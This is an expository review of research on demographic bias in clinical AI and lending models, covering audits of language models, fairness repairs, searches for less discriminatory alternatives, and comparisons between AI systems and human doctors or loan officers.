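In 2026, *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested OpenEvidence with the same four questions. Tens of thousands of American doctors use this system daily, and it bases its answers on medical literature. Its answers on urgency, testing and treatment were consistent across 20 patient descriptions. But it recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of answers about homeless patients and 47% of answers about Black transgender women, compared with 9% when the case did not mention identity.

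The largest recent test of pain treatment found almost no effect of race or sex. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations in November 2026. They used six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier study. They varied each patient's race or ethnicity (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and sex, which they either stated or signalled through a name. They used names because a model may have learned to answer carefully when a prompt mentions race.

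None of their 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In the clinician's cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points on a scale of 0 to 10. When they applied the correction within each model separately, six differences remained significant, all of them higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients. The opioid results are less certain, since differences of up to about 16 percentage points in how often a model offered opioids remain possible even in those 50 cases. The proprietary models tested were also small (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and larger models might behave differently.

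These findings are compatible with the results for OpenEvidence. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex and asked only about pain, whereas OpenEvidence's answers varied most with homelessness and gender identity, and on questions about mental health. Young and Matthews also cite an audit of emergency triage in which mentioning homelessness, drug use or psychiatric history in a record led to harmful changes in priority, but changing the patient's race did not. Audits limited to race and sex would miss such effects.

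Researchers also need to know how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. One small model in the pain study, Ministral 3 14B, gave different pain ratings in 35% of pairs of identical requests. If a model changes 10% of its answers when the patient's race changes and 9% when nothing changes, race may have had no effect. For this reason, raw figures such as those in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) are hard to interpret. When the patient's demographics changed, one version of Google's MedGemma assigned the same urgency in 25% of comparisons, GPT-OSS-120B in 74%, and a specially trained version of Qwen in 96%.

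A model can also treat all groups equally badly. In the researchers' cases, Llama 3.2 3B gave every patient with the same condition the same pain rating. In the clinician's cases, it recommended the high opioid dose for 93% of white men, although the clinician had chosen the low dose every time. A higher dose may sometimes be right, but hardly that often. The share of white men recommended the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across the configurations, so a patient's treatment would depend far more on which model the hospital had bought than on the patient's race.

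Changing a patient's description also cannot show how well a model diagnoses real patients. A model may give the same answer for a man and a woman with identical symptoms and still miss more heart attacks in women, whose symptoms can differ. A model can also be calibrated within each group and still give different answers when only the patient's gender changes. *EQUITRIAGE (2026)* swapped the patient's gender in 9,346 emergency cases and found both directional bias in triage and calibration within groups. A hospital therefore needs to test a language model both on altered descriptions and on real patients with known outcomes.

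### When a different answer is sound medicine

A doctor has reason to order a pregnancy test for a 25-year-old woman with abdominal pain, but not for a man with the same symptom. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups*, add that skin type changes how a skin lesion looks. Forcing a model to ignore such traits can make it less accurate, including for patients who already receive poor care.

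A diagnostic system's answers can justifiably differ between patients with and without a trait if, given everything else the doctor knows, the trait affects how likely a disease is or how well a treatment works. The difference should also be about as large as the evidence supports. Researchers can distinguish bias from a justified difference by deciding before the test whether, and how much, the trait should matter. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning (2026)* used cases written by clinicians in which, according to standard texts and guidelines, the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. If a model's diagnoses in such a case change with the patient's sex by more than its answers usually vary, the change has no medical justification.

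By this standard, the differences by income look like bias. A patient's income does not affect whether a head injury has caused bleeding, so it is no reason to withhold a scan. Mental health screening is less clear-cut, because a doctor may have good reason to ask homeless patients about mental illness if it is more common among them. But this hardly justifies recommending an assessment in about four out of five emergency cases.

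Extra care can also harm patients. In the first version of their test, Omar and colleagues found that the models recommended invasive procedures more often for some marginalised groups, including Black and homeless patients. An unnecessary procedure exposes a patient to risk for no benefit. A needless mental health referral wastes a patient's time, and if it is made only because the patient is gay, it also demeans the patient in Hellman's sense.

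### Small gaps in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease

Some systems do well in tests across groups. In *AD-CARE*, Hou, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model chooses among specialised tools, such as programs that measure brain volume, and combines their results according to clinical guidelines. The system classified people as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease, and was right in 84.9% of 10,303 cases from six collections.

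Hou and colleagues compared the diagnostic system with five language models working alone, looking at results for Asian, Black and white patients and for four age groups. On four measures, including the share of ill patients detected, the system's spread between racial groups was on average 21% to 68% smaller, and its spread between age groups was 28% to 51% smaller. It performed as well as or better than the other models for most groups, so it did not reduce the spread by lowering performance for the better-served groups.

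This is good evidence that a more accurate system can also be more equal. It is weaker evidence of how the system would work in an ordinary clinic, because most of the data came from research programmes and specialist centres. In the largest collection, participants averaged about 16 years of education, roughly enough for a university degree. Education affects scores on memory tests, but the researchers did not compare results by education, language or income. The two hospital collections came from China and included only one racial group. Accuracy ranged from 80.4% to 98.8% between collections, so a hospital would still need to test the system on its own patients.

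Brain tumour software also showed only small differences by sex and age. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 tumour-outlining models on scans from 648 patients. The models were slightly more accurate for men, and the effects of age were inconsistent. Accuracy depended much more on the type of tumour and how much of it surgeons had removed. Comparing only the averages for men and women would have missed the patients for whom the models worked worst.

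### Using a system that nobody has tested for some patients

Hospitals can rarely look up such results before they buy. Ruffle and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. They cite an analysis of 691 of them, which found that 95.5% had no demographic information about the patients used to evaluate them. That leaves about 31 devices, and some of those may have described their test patients without giving error rates for each group. Manufacturers may have run tests without publishing them, but unpublished tests do not help a hospital choose. A small American clinic may be able to meet its legal duty by asking the developer for results by race and sex, but the developer may have none.

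If a hospital uses an untested diagnostic system, patients could object that it risked their health without finding out how large the risk was, even if the system turns out to work equally well for everyone. In Eidelson's terms, failing to check is disrespectful whatever the result would have been. On an account of discrimination based only on actual harm, these patients would have no complaint, because the hospital may have harmed nobody.

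Part of the complaint is that the hospital has better evidence about some patients than about others. If most of the test patients were white, the overall result is good evidence of how well the system works for white patients, but weak evidence of how well it works for everyone else. If the hospital had no evidence about anyone, it would be careless towards all its patients, but it would not be singling out a group.

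Waiting for complete evidence could also harm patients. If a hospital has too few radiologists, software with some unknown weaknesses may still find cancers on scans that would otherwise go unread for weeks. Some groups are too small for any single hospital to measure the software's accuracy on them precisely, and withholding the software from their members would deny them its benefits because of their race or age. Hospitals don't usually publish each radiologist's missed-case rate by patients' race, so it may seem unfair to demand more of software.

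Software is much easier to test than a radiologist. Measuring one radiologist's errors in several groups could take years, whereas a hospital can run a model on thousands of archived images without involving any patients. Labeling those images reliably takes skilled work, but some tests are cheap. For example, Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for all the answers from commercially hosted models in their pain study.

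A hospital wrongs a group of patients if it uses the software on them without running a test it could reasonably have run, even if the software later proves accurate for them. When a group is too small to test, the hospital can use the software without wronging those patients, provided it tells their doctors how little it knows about the software's accuracy for them and keeps checking for missed disease.

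## Changing a model that shows a disparity

If a lender's model rejects Black applicants at a higher rate, or a hospital's model misses disease at a higher rate in women, the institution can often change the model instead of abandoning it. A developer can improve the data, choose a better target for the model to predict, remove an input, retrain the model with a penalty for unequal results, or set a separate decision threshold for each group.

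### Four repairs and what they cost

Better data and a better prediction target deal with the cause of a disparity. In the hospital case, for example, predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected. But good records are expensive, because a hospital has to test more patients and a lender has to make some loans it would normally refuse. Artificial images are cheaper. *FairGen* (2026) describes an image generator that was guided by physicians' preferences towards medically relevant detail. On three outside collections, diagnostic models trained with its images had competitive accuracy but mixed results on fairness.

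Removing an input requires only one round of retraining. The model loses any predictive information that its other inputs don't also provide. In a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs, this loss may be very small, but the disparity may also hardly change because other proxies remain.

A fairness penalty changes what the model tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises prediction error, and the developer adds a second term:

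$$L = L_{\text{error}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{gap}}$$

A larger λ reduces the gap between groups more, but also lowers the model's accuracy more. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds, in each small batch of training images, the age, race or sex group whose ill patients have the lowest average score. It penalises the model if those patients score below healthy people. It also finds the group whose healthy patients score highest, and penalises the model if they score above ill people.

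Kurian and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 eye scans and 82,282 chest X-rays. Their measure of disparity is zero when every group has the same detection and false alarm rates. On the eye scans, the method reduced this measure from 0.354 to 0.226, averaged over age, race and sex, which still left much of the gap. The area under the curve fell by 0.006 on the eye scans and 0.007 on the X-rays, while one rival method reduced it by as much as 0.061.

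Separate thresholds change how the institution acts on a model's scores without changing the model. Suppose an X-ray model understates women's risk, so that women who score 1% and men who score 2% both have a 2% chance of a tumour. If the hospital scans women who score at least 1% and men who score at least 2%, it applies the same standard of actual risk to both. If the scores were already accurate, those thresholds would send women for scans at a lower actual risk than men, and the hospital would need another justification. In both cases, the lower threshold would give more healthy women false alarms.

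A US lender cannot set different score thresholds by race or sex, because it would then approve one applicant and refuse another with the same score because of a protected characteristic. Most lenders also avoid fairness penalties and similar methods, which use borrowers' race during training even if the finished model never receives it. They fear that courts would treat this as direct discrimination. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports this fear but disputes the legal reading behind it. Removing an input seems safe to lenders because it applies to every applicant alike.

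### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

*Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the three-step test for indirect discrimination, the person complaining has to show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the lender about as well. A refused applicant has neither the lender's records nor its software, so in practice only the lender can search for an alternative. Regulation B no longer gives lenders a reason to search, but the Fair Housing Act and some state laws still do.

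A careful search has six steps:

1. Measure the original model's accuracy and adverse impact ratio on applicants whose records the developer did not use in training.
2. Decide how much accuracy an alternative may lose, before seeing any candidates.
3. Produce candidates by removing inputs, changing the model's settings or simply training it again.
4. Discard the candidates that lose too much accuracy, and choose the one with the highest adverse impact ratio among the rest.
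5. Test that model on fresh records, because the best of many candidates may owe part of its result to luck.
6. Record what the search found and why the lender adopted or rejected the alternative.

The figures in this table are invented. Accuracy is the area under the curve.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Loss of accuracy | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.720 | – | 0.70 |
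| Same method, trained again | 0.720 | None | 0.73 |
| One input removed | 0.716 | 0.6% | 0.76 |
| Different inputs and settings | 0.708 | 1.7% | 0.81 |
| Simple model with few inputs | 0.690 | 4.2% | 0.88 |

A lender that accepts no loss would choose the retrained model. One that accepts a loss of up to 1% would remove the input, and one that accepts up to 2% would adopt the model with different inputs and settings. If the lender still approves 60% of white applicants, this last model would raise approvals of Black applicants from 420 to about 486 per 1,000. How far a lender reduces the disparity therefore depends as much on the loss it accepts as on how well it searches for alternatives.

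The second model can have a smaller disparity without being less accurate. Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply, and two models agree about everyone except 100 applicants close to the cut-off. Among the clear cases, both models approve 260 white and 190 Black applicants. Among the borderline cases, the first approves 40 white and 10 Black applicants, and the second approves 25 of each. If the models are right equally often about the borderline applicants, they are equally accurate overall, but the first has an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 and the second has a ratio of 0.75.

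Chance can decide which of these models a lender ends up with, because training is partly random. For instance, the program may sample the records randomly or process them in a random order. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026; first released December 2025) retrained models thousands of times on public data about incomes, employment and mortgages. The gap between white and other people's selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. In most cases the model with the smallest gap was nearly as accurate as the others. The main exception was one type of model on the mortgage data, where choosing the smallest gap could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

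### When the search may stop

A lender could always train one more model, and critics of these searches complain that nobody has said how many are enough. Hays and colleagues propose that a lender continue as long as the expected improvement from another model is worth the cost of training it.

Let u be the smallest gap in approval rates that the lender has found so far. The expected improvement from the next model is the chance that it beats u, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The lender knows neither number, but it can put a ceiling on both. The improvement cannot exceed u, since that would bring the gap to zero. And if better models were common, the lender would probably have found one already. After t models (where t is at least 2), the chance that the next one is better is at most

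$$\bar p_t = 1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\delta}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

where δ is the risk that the guarantee fails. The lender may stop once u × p̄ₜ falls below the smallest improvement it considers worth the cost. If the best gap so far is 10 percentage points and δ is 5%, the expected improvement from another model is at most 1.1 points after 60 models, 0.18 after 500 and 0.1 after 1,000. The lender can check these figures as it goes along without weakening the guarantee.

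The ceiling is cautious. In the experiments, the true expected improvement per model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten. The guarantee also depends on an assumption about chance error, because the lender measures each gap on a limited number of applicants.

Hays and colleagues trained on samples of 3,000 records. Lenders may have millions, so their retrained models would probably differ less from one another and offer smaller gains. The guarantee also covers only repetitions of one training procedure, so a lender might prove that further retraining is pointless and still have overlooked a better target or a less harmful set of inputs.

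With this method, the lender still decides how much a smaller gap is worth, but that decision is easier to see. If a model costs a few dollars to train and the lender stops while large improvements are still likely, a regulator can work out how little the lender valued those improvements.

### How US lenders search in practice

Few lenders search this thoroughly. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people from dozens of organisations, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team, which many technology companies lack.

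The team usually begins by ranking models by how directly they affect customers. It then reviews the models' inputs, and some lenders sort possible inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Models that approve or price loans get the fullest tests, often including the adverse impact ratio. If the disparity is too large by the lender's own standard, the team looks for an alternative.

Most participants said their main method was to remove one input at a time and retrain the model. Several thought this no longer worked, since a complex model can replace one input with a combination of others. A few described much larger searches, in which they trained up to thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1% to 2% of the best. One engineer's firm used a neural network method to reduce bias and found it far more effective than removing inputs.

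The tolerance of 1% to 2% is not an industry standard. A former regulator knew several companies that accepted no loss. One vendor described modellers who would reject an alternative model that scored 0.49 on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, because the original scored 0.50. Participants also noticed that this strictness is inconsistent with how lenders treat models that become less accurate as the economy changes. One asked why a lender that lets a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

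Many lenders also keep their modellers away from demographic data. One team builds the model, and a separate team with estimates of borrowers' race tests it. At some lenders the modellers may not see the results. An engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Another engineer left a company partly because of this separation. A lawyer's firm lets modellers use an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, for fear that they could otherwise infer the demographic information. Some lenders have begun to let the modelling team test for disparities after it has built its best model.

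Even when the fair lending team finds an alternative, business executives decide whether to use it. They can reject it as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Some team members said they appealed to colleagues' consciences, and one asked colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

Lenders did this work mainly because of supervision. Financial regulators can examine a lender without waiting for a complaint, and participants worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". But supervision also limited the work. Lenders tested mainly for race and sex because examiners seemed satisfied with that, and some put more effort into documents defending a disparity than into reducing it. One lawyer's firm often skipped the tests for models built on ordinary credit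 data, partly because it was not sure what it would change.

The study relies on interviews about people's own work, and participants may have wanted to present themselves or their employers well. The sample included nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Black and colleagues did not measure how far any search reduced a disparity or what it cost in profit. They finished their interviews before the CFPB removed the effects test. If examinations were the main motive, many lenders will probably search less now that federal examiners have stopped asking about unintended disparities, but nobody has yet measured this.

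### Closing a gap by serving some patients worse

A smaller gap between groups of patients can conceal levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses future cases more often in Black patients than in white patients.

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients will develop cancer, and the system identifies 70 of the Black patients and 90 of the white ones. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients so that the system identifies 80 of them, and decides that lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. The developer could close the remaining gap by reclassifying ten of the 90 identified white patients as low risk. The detection rates would then be equal, but ten more people would have cancers that nobody was looking for, and no Black patient would be better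 off.

Software can arrive at this automatically, though no doctor would propose it. A requirement of equal detection rates is met whether the rate in both groups is 90% or 50%. Developers usually ask for the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Equalizing the rates by changing decisions about borderline patients in both groups loses the least accuracy, because the model's predictions for those patients were the least certain. Raising the worse-served group to 90% would mean changing decisions based on more certain predictions, which would reduce accuracy more.

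Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, on public income and credit data. In the results they report, the rate for the worse-off group rose and the rate for the better-off group fell. They also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods made detection worse on average for every group. Developers often report only the size of the gap, which hides these losses.

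The same thing can happen in lending. If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, it can raise its adverse impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 by cutting white approvals to 52.5%. It would turn away 75 more of every thousand white applicants without approving any more Black applicants.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates. The hospital might require the system to find at least 85% of cancers in every group. The hospital would then have to accept more false alarms among Black patients than it first wanted, or pay for better data, but it would have no reason to make the system worse for white patients.

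Some egalitarians value equality for its effects, such as less stigma and more solidarity. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down is likely to have the opposite effects, because it shows too little concern for the patients it harms and gives nothing to the others. Their objection does not apply when one patient's loss makes another's gain possible, as when a hospital has too few scanners for everyone.

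### Whether a repair lasts at a new hospital

Even a repair that helps patients may work only on images like those the developer used. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

Several repair methods worked well on the Boston images. The rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Repaired models closed that gap with a similar area under the curve. Across the study, however, fairer models were sometimes worse calibrated between groups.

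The models' fairness was less predictable on images from other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient trait. In five of them, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the other collections. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness on the other collections. Moving a model to a new hospital can also affect groups differently. One model trained on Californian X-rays had about the same rate of wrongly labelling ill patients as healthy for men and women. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

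A developer who has only one hospital's data might therefore choose the wrong model by picking the one with the smallest gap. Yang and colleagues found that models that encoded the least information about patients' demographics stayed fairer on average. This is a useful guide, but Askari and Golnari's results for race and sex suggest it will not always work.

Later research has produced more repairs but little evidence from working hospitals. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. About 86% reported success, but each defined success in its own way, and none tested its repair in a clinical setting. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found the same lack of evidence in 78 more specialised studies.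 Among the 27 that tested a model at an outside centre, accuracy fell by a median of 0.064.

Recent experiments have similar limits. Kurian and colleagues trained and tested their fairness penalty on the same two collections. Wohlrapp and colleagues tried repairing the programs that clean up scans before diagnosis. The better of their two methods reduced the gap between the sexes by a median of 16.5%, which would shrink a gap of five percentage points to about four.

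*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* adds that even good results on another hospital's old records cannot show how a model will behave in use, because patients and practices change. A hospital that buys a repaired model should therefore repeat its own tests once the model is in use.

### How much accuracy or profit to give up

American law has never specified how much extra cost a lender must accept to use a less discriminatory alternative. In 2020, HUD said that lenders need not accept an alternative with "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some additional cost would not rule an alternative out. Hays and colleagues think court decisions fall somewhere between these two positions.

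The loss of accuracy a lender tolerates as its model deteriorates is one benchmark for how much it could accept to reduce a disparity. If a 2.5% loss does not threaten the business, it is hard to argue that the lender cannot accept a 1% loss to let more Black applicants borrow. The comparison is imperfect because a lender can end a gradual decline by retraining, whereas a less accurate alternative costs it money from the first day. Still, a lender that refuses any loss, however small, gives applicants' interests no weight when they conflict with its own.

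It would be better to compare the actual gains and losses. Suppose an alternative model costs a lender $100,000 a year in profit and approves 500 more Black applicants who repay. The lender gives up $200 for each of them. If a wrongful refusal costs a good borrower $600, as in the earlier example, the change is worth making. The calculation must also include the harm to any additional borrowers who default. The lender might also recover some of its loss by raising interest rates for everyone.

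A hospital's position is different because accuracy mainly benefits its patients. If the area under the curve falls by 0.007, the model ranks the ill patient higher in seven fewer of every 1,000 random pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. Depending on the threshold, this may lead to more false alarms or more missed tumours. Some additional false alarms are usually acceptable if the model finds more disease in a group it had served badly. Additional missed tumours in another group are much harder to justify, even if the total number of missed tumours falls.

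Hospitals can often avoid that trade-off. If a hospital lowers the model's threshold for the badly served group, it finds more of that group's tumours and leaves everyone else's results unchanged, provided it has enough staff and scanners for the additional tests. It can pay for those tests, or for better training data, without causing another patient to miss a diagnosis. A hospital should therefore be willing to spend considerably more than a lender on fixing a model before accepting that it serves some patients worse.

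## Comparing the model with loan officers and doctors

Even a repaired model usually leaves some disparity between groups. Whether a bank should use it anyway depends partly on what would happen otherwise. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 12% of the Black applicants who would repay and 10% of the white ones. If the bank's loan officers wrongly refuse 20% of those Black applicants and 12% of the white ones, withdrawing the model would leave both groups worse off and widen the gap.

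### The same cases and the same measure

Suppose officers at a bank's branches approve 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.75. The model on the bank's website approves 70% and 56%, a ratio of 0.80. The model's higher ratio may reflect who applies online rather than fairer decisions. If Black applicants with good credit records prefer the website, the branch officers might have approved just as many of the Black applicants who applied there. The bank can compare the model with its officers on the same applicants by running the model on files the officers have already decided.

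The model and the officers should approve the same number of people in the comparison, because a more generous cut-off usually raises the adverse impact ratio by itself. The bank also needs to use the same measure for both, so it cannot compare the officers' approval rates with the model's error rates. Lenders can compare approvals more easily than errors, because they don't see whether refused applicants would have repaid.

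Hospitals can come closer to a fair comparison by giving doctors and software the same scans from patients whose true diagnosis is known. But a radiologist normally also has the patient's history and blood tests, so a comparison on images alone understates what the radiologist can do. Many hospitals are choosing between a doctor working alone and a doctor working with the software, and testing the software alone doesn't measure how well either option performs.

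### Three comparisons in mortgage lending

*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compares interest rates at online lenders and other lenders on loans with a government-backed guarantee, from the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or from the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Because the guarantee covers default, the risk of default cannot easily explain why a lender charges two comparable borrowers different rates. Black and Latino borrowers still paid more than others of equal risk, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. The gap was about the same at online lenders as at others on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans. Online lenders had a smaller gap on FHA loans made from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

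Some of this gap may reflect how borrowers chose to pay. Federal Reserve economists Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo argue from FHA data that groups differ in how often they pay "discount points", an upfront fee that buys a lower rate. Lenders may also charge more to people with few other lenders to turn to, and both loan officers and software can do this. Coots and colleagues note that American courts have rejected such market conditions as a justification for unequal prices.

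The 2019 working paper by Bartlett and colleagues also concluded that online lenders did not discriminate in approvals. According to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants. The published article's abstract reports only on interest rates.

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues predicted default on US mortgages with traditional statistics and then with machine learning, leaving race out of both models. Their summary of an earlier draft for VoxEU, an economics website, covers about 10 million loans. About 65% of white and Asian borrowers looked less risky under machine learning, but only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers did.

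The newer model might have inferred borrowers' race from its other inputs. To test this, Fuster and colleagues added race to the older model, which produced less than a tenth of the newer model's improvement in accuracy. Most of the improvement came from combining permitted inputs, such as income and credit score, in more complex ways. In their simulation of lenders' decisions, the unequal gains also appeared in interest rates, but machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get approved for loans.

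*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) comes closest to comparing people and software on the same cases. US lenders run most mortgage applications through underwriting software from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA. The software recommends for or against approval without using race or neighbourhood, and an underwriter at the lender then decides. Bhutta and colleagues' 2024 working paper covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. If lenders had followed the software's recommendations, the gap would still have been about nine percentage points.

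Software and a lender can have similar racial gaps in refusal rates while refusing different applicants. Suppose the software would refuse 20 of 100 Black applicants and 10 of 100 white ones. The lender refuses the same number from each group, but it approves six of those 20 Black applicants and five of those 10 white ones, and refuses six other Black applicants and five other white ones instead. The lender therefore approves 30% of the Black applicants the software would refuse and 50% of the white ones, although the gap in refusal rates is still 10 percentage points.

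Bhutta and colleagues found that, among applicants with similar records, lenders more often refused minority applicants whom the software had recommended and more often approved white applicants whom it had not. Among applicants with the same recommendation, the refusal rate was 4.3 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white ones. Adjusting for credit score, debts and other known risks reduced this gap to two points, compared with about eight in a similar study of the early 1990s.

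Even a gap of two percentage points may overstate the bias. The software cannot use race, yet its denial rate was 1.5 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants who looked identical in the data, so the data must lack some risk factors, such as savings. Lenders that were lenient with white applicants also had almost no unexplained racial gap in denials, which suggests that stricter lenders held all applicants to tougher standards on those missing factors.

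| Study | What it compares | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | Online and other lenders, with different borrowers | Interest rates | Similar racial gaps on some loans, smaller gaps online on others |
| Fuster and colleagues | Older and newer models, for the same borrowers | Predicted risk, simulated rates and approvals | Unequal gains in predicted risk and rates, but better access to approval for disadvantaged groups |
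| Bhutta and colleagues | Lenders and software, on the same applications | Approvals | Similar overall gaps, with one to two points unexplained by known risks |

These results are compatible, because online lenders could stop rejecting minority applicants unfairly and still charge them more. The economists also disagree about what counts as discrimination. Suppose a lender requires more savings than the software does, and more Black applicants fall short. Bhutta and colleagues would call this discrimination only if the lender treated people with the same risk differently because of race, which it doesn't. Bartlett and colleagues ask whether creditworthiness explains the difference, so they could object if the extra requirement didn't help predict repayment. Bhutta and colleagues accept that such requirements may not be entirely justified when the government carries most of the risk.

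Removing underwriters would therefore do little to narrow the approval gap, because most of it comes from risk factors that both people and software use. Some human influence might also remain, because an automated decision still depends on who helped the applicant with the paperwork. Lenders often explained the remaining refusals by saying that an application was incomplete or that they could not verify something. Bhutta and colleagues cite research in which minority applicants were more likely to complete an application when they had a minority loan officer.

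### Language models as underwriters

Lenders have begun to use language models for parts of an underwriter's job, such as checking bank statements. In early tests, Black applicants assessed by GPT-4 needed credit scores about 120 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to have the same approval rate, according to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found bias in the same direction in several generations of models, especially on riskier loans. Simple changes to the models' instructions reduced the bias.

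*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) compared five open models with actual mortgage lending. In the more detailed version of its test, four of the models produced larger racial gaps in interest rates than the risk-adjusted gaps an earlier study had found among real borrowers. By that comparison, using those four models would have made lending less fair.

Later tests have mostly found no racial gap in the final decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same financial details but different names. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names, a difference of two applications.

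*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. The researchers changed only the names, and asked the models to rate single applications, to accept or reject them, and to rank four at a time. None of the 36 planned racial comparisons remained significant after correction. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any racial difference they measured, or larger. In lending, the ranking test could still have missed a penalty of up to 0.13 places. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 11 models. Demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions on average, which is within the noise, while cues of authority changed 5.8%.

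These tests mostly signalled race through names alone, whereas Bowen and colleagues also stated it outright or hinted at it through location. A model that makes equal decisions can also be easy to bias. Tripathy and Buckmann measured the average difference between the model's internal activations for Black and white applicants. Adding an amplified version of this difference back into certain layers reversed nearly all decisions of some kinds. Adjusting fewer than 6,000 of the model's parameters made it consistently biased. A lender that adapts a language model to its own work should repeat the test afterwards.

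Bias can also enter before the final decision. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, asked seven models which deposits in an applicant's bank statement could be of foreign origin. The models picked out 15.7% of deposits from people and companies with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. For names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, the figure was 92.4%. An underwriter who relies on these answers may ask some applicants for explanations that others don't have to give. A lender can check whether its own staff do the same by giving them the same statements.

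### Doctors with and without a model

A model can make doctors more accurate on average and still widen the gap in accuracy between groups of patients. Groh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors. Without a model's help, the dermatologists identified the disease in 38% of cases and the primary care doctors in 19%. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Advice from a model designed to work equally well across skin tones raised the accuracy of both groups by more than 33%, but widened the primary care doctors' gap in accuracy between light and dark skin.

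This can happen when doctors take the model's advice more often for some patients than for others. Suppose doctors alone diagnose 60% of patients correctly, the model diagnoses 80% correctly, and both rates are the same for light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. The doctors adopt the model's answer for 90% of light-skinned patients and 50% of dark-skinned patients, but can't tell when it is right. Their accuracy rises to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78% for light-skinned patients and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70% for dark-skinned patients. Accuracy improves for both groups, but a gap of eight percentage points opens between them.

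Patients with dark skin would be worse off if the hospital withdrew this model. They can still complain that they got half the benefit available to them, and that the hospital never checked how its doctors were using the model's advice.

Hou and colleagues gave their Alzheimer's system to neurologists and radiologists, whose accuracy rose by 6% to 11% while the time they took fell by more than half. Those figures are averages over all patients, so they don't show whether doctors improved equally for each racial group. The system's smaller racial gaps benefit patients only if doctors follow its good advice about equally often for patients of every race.

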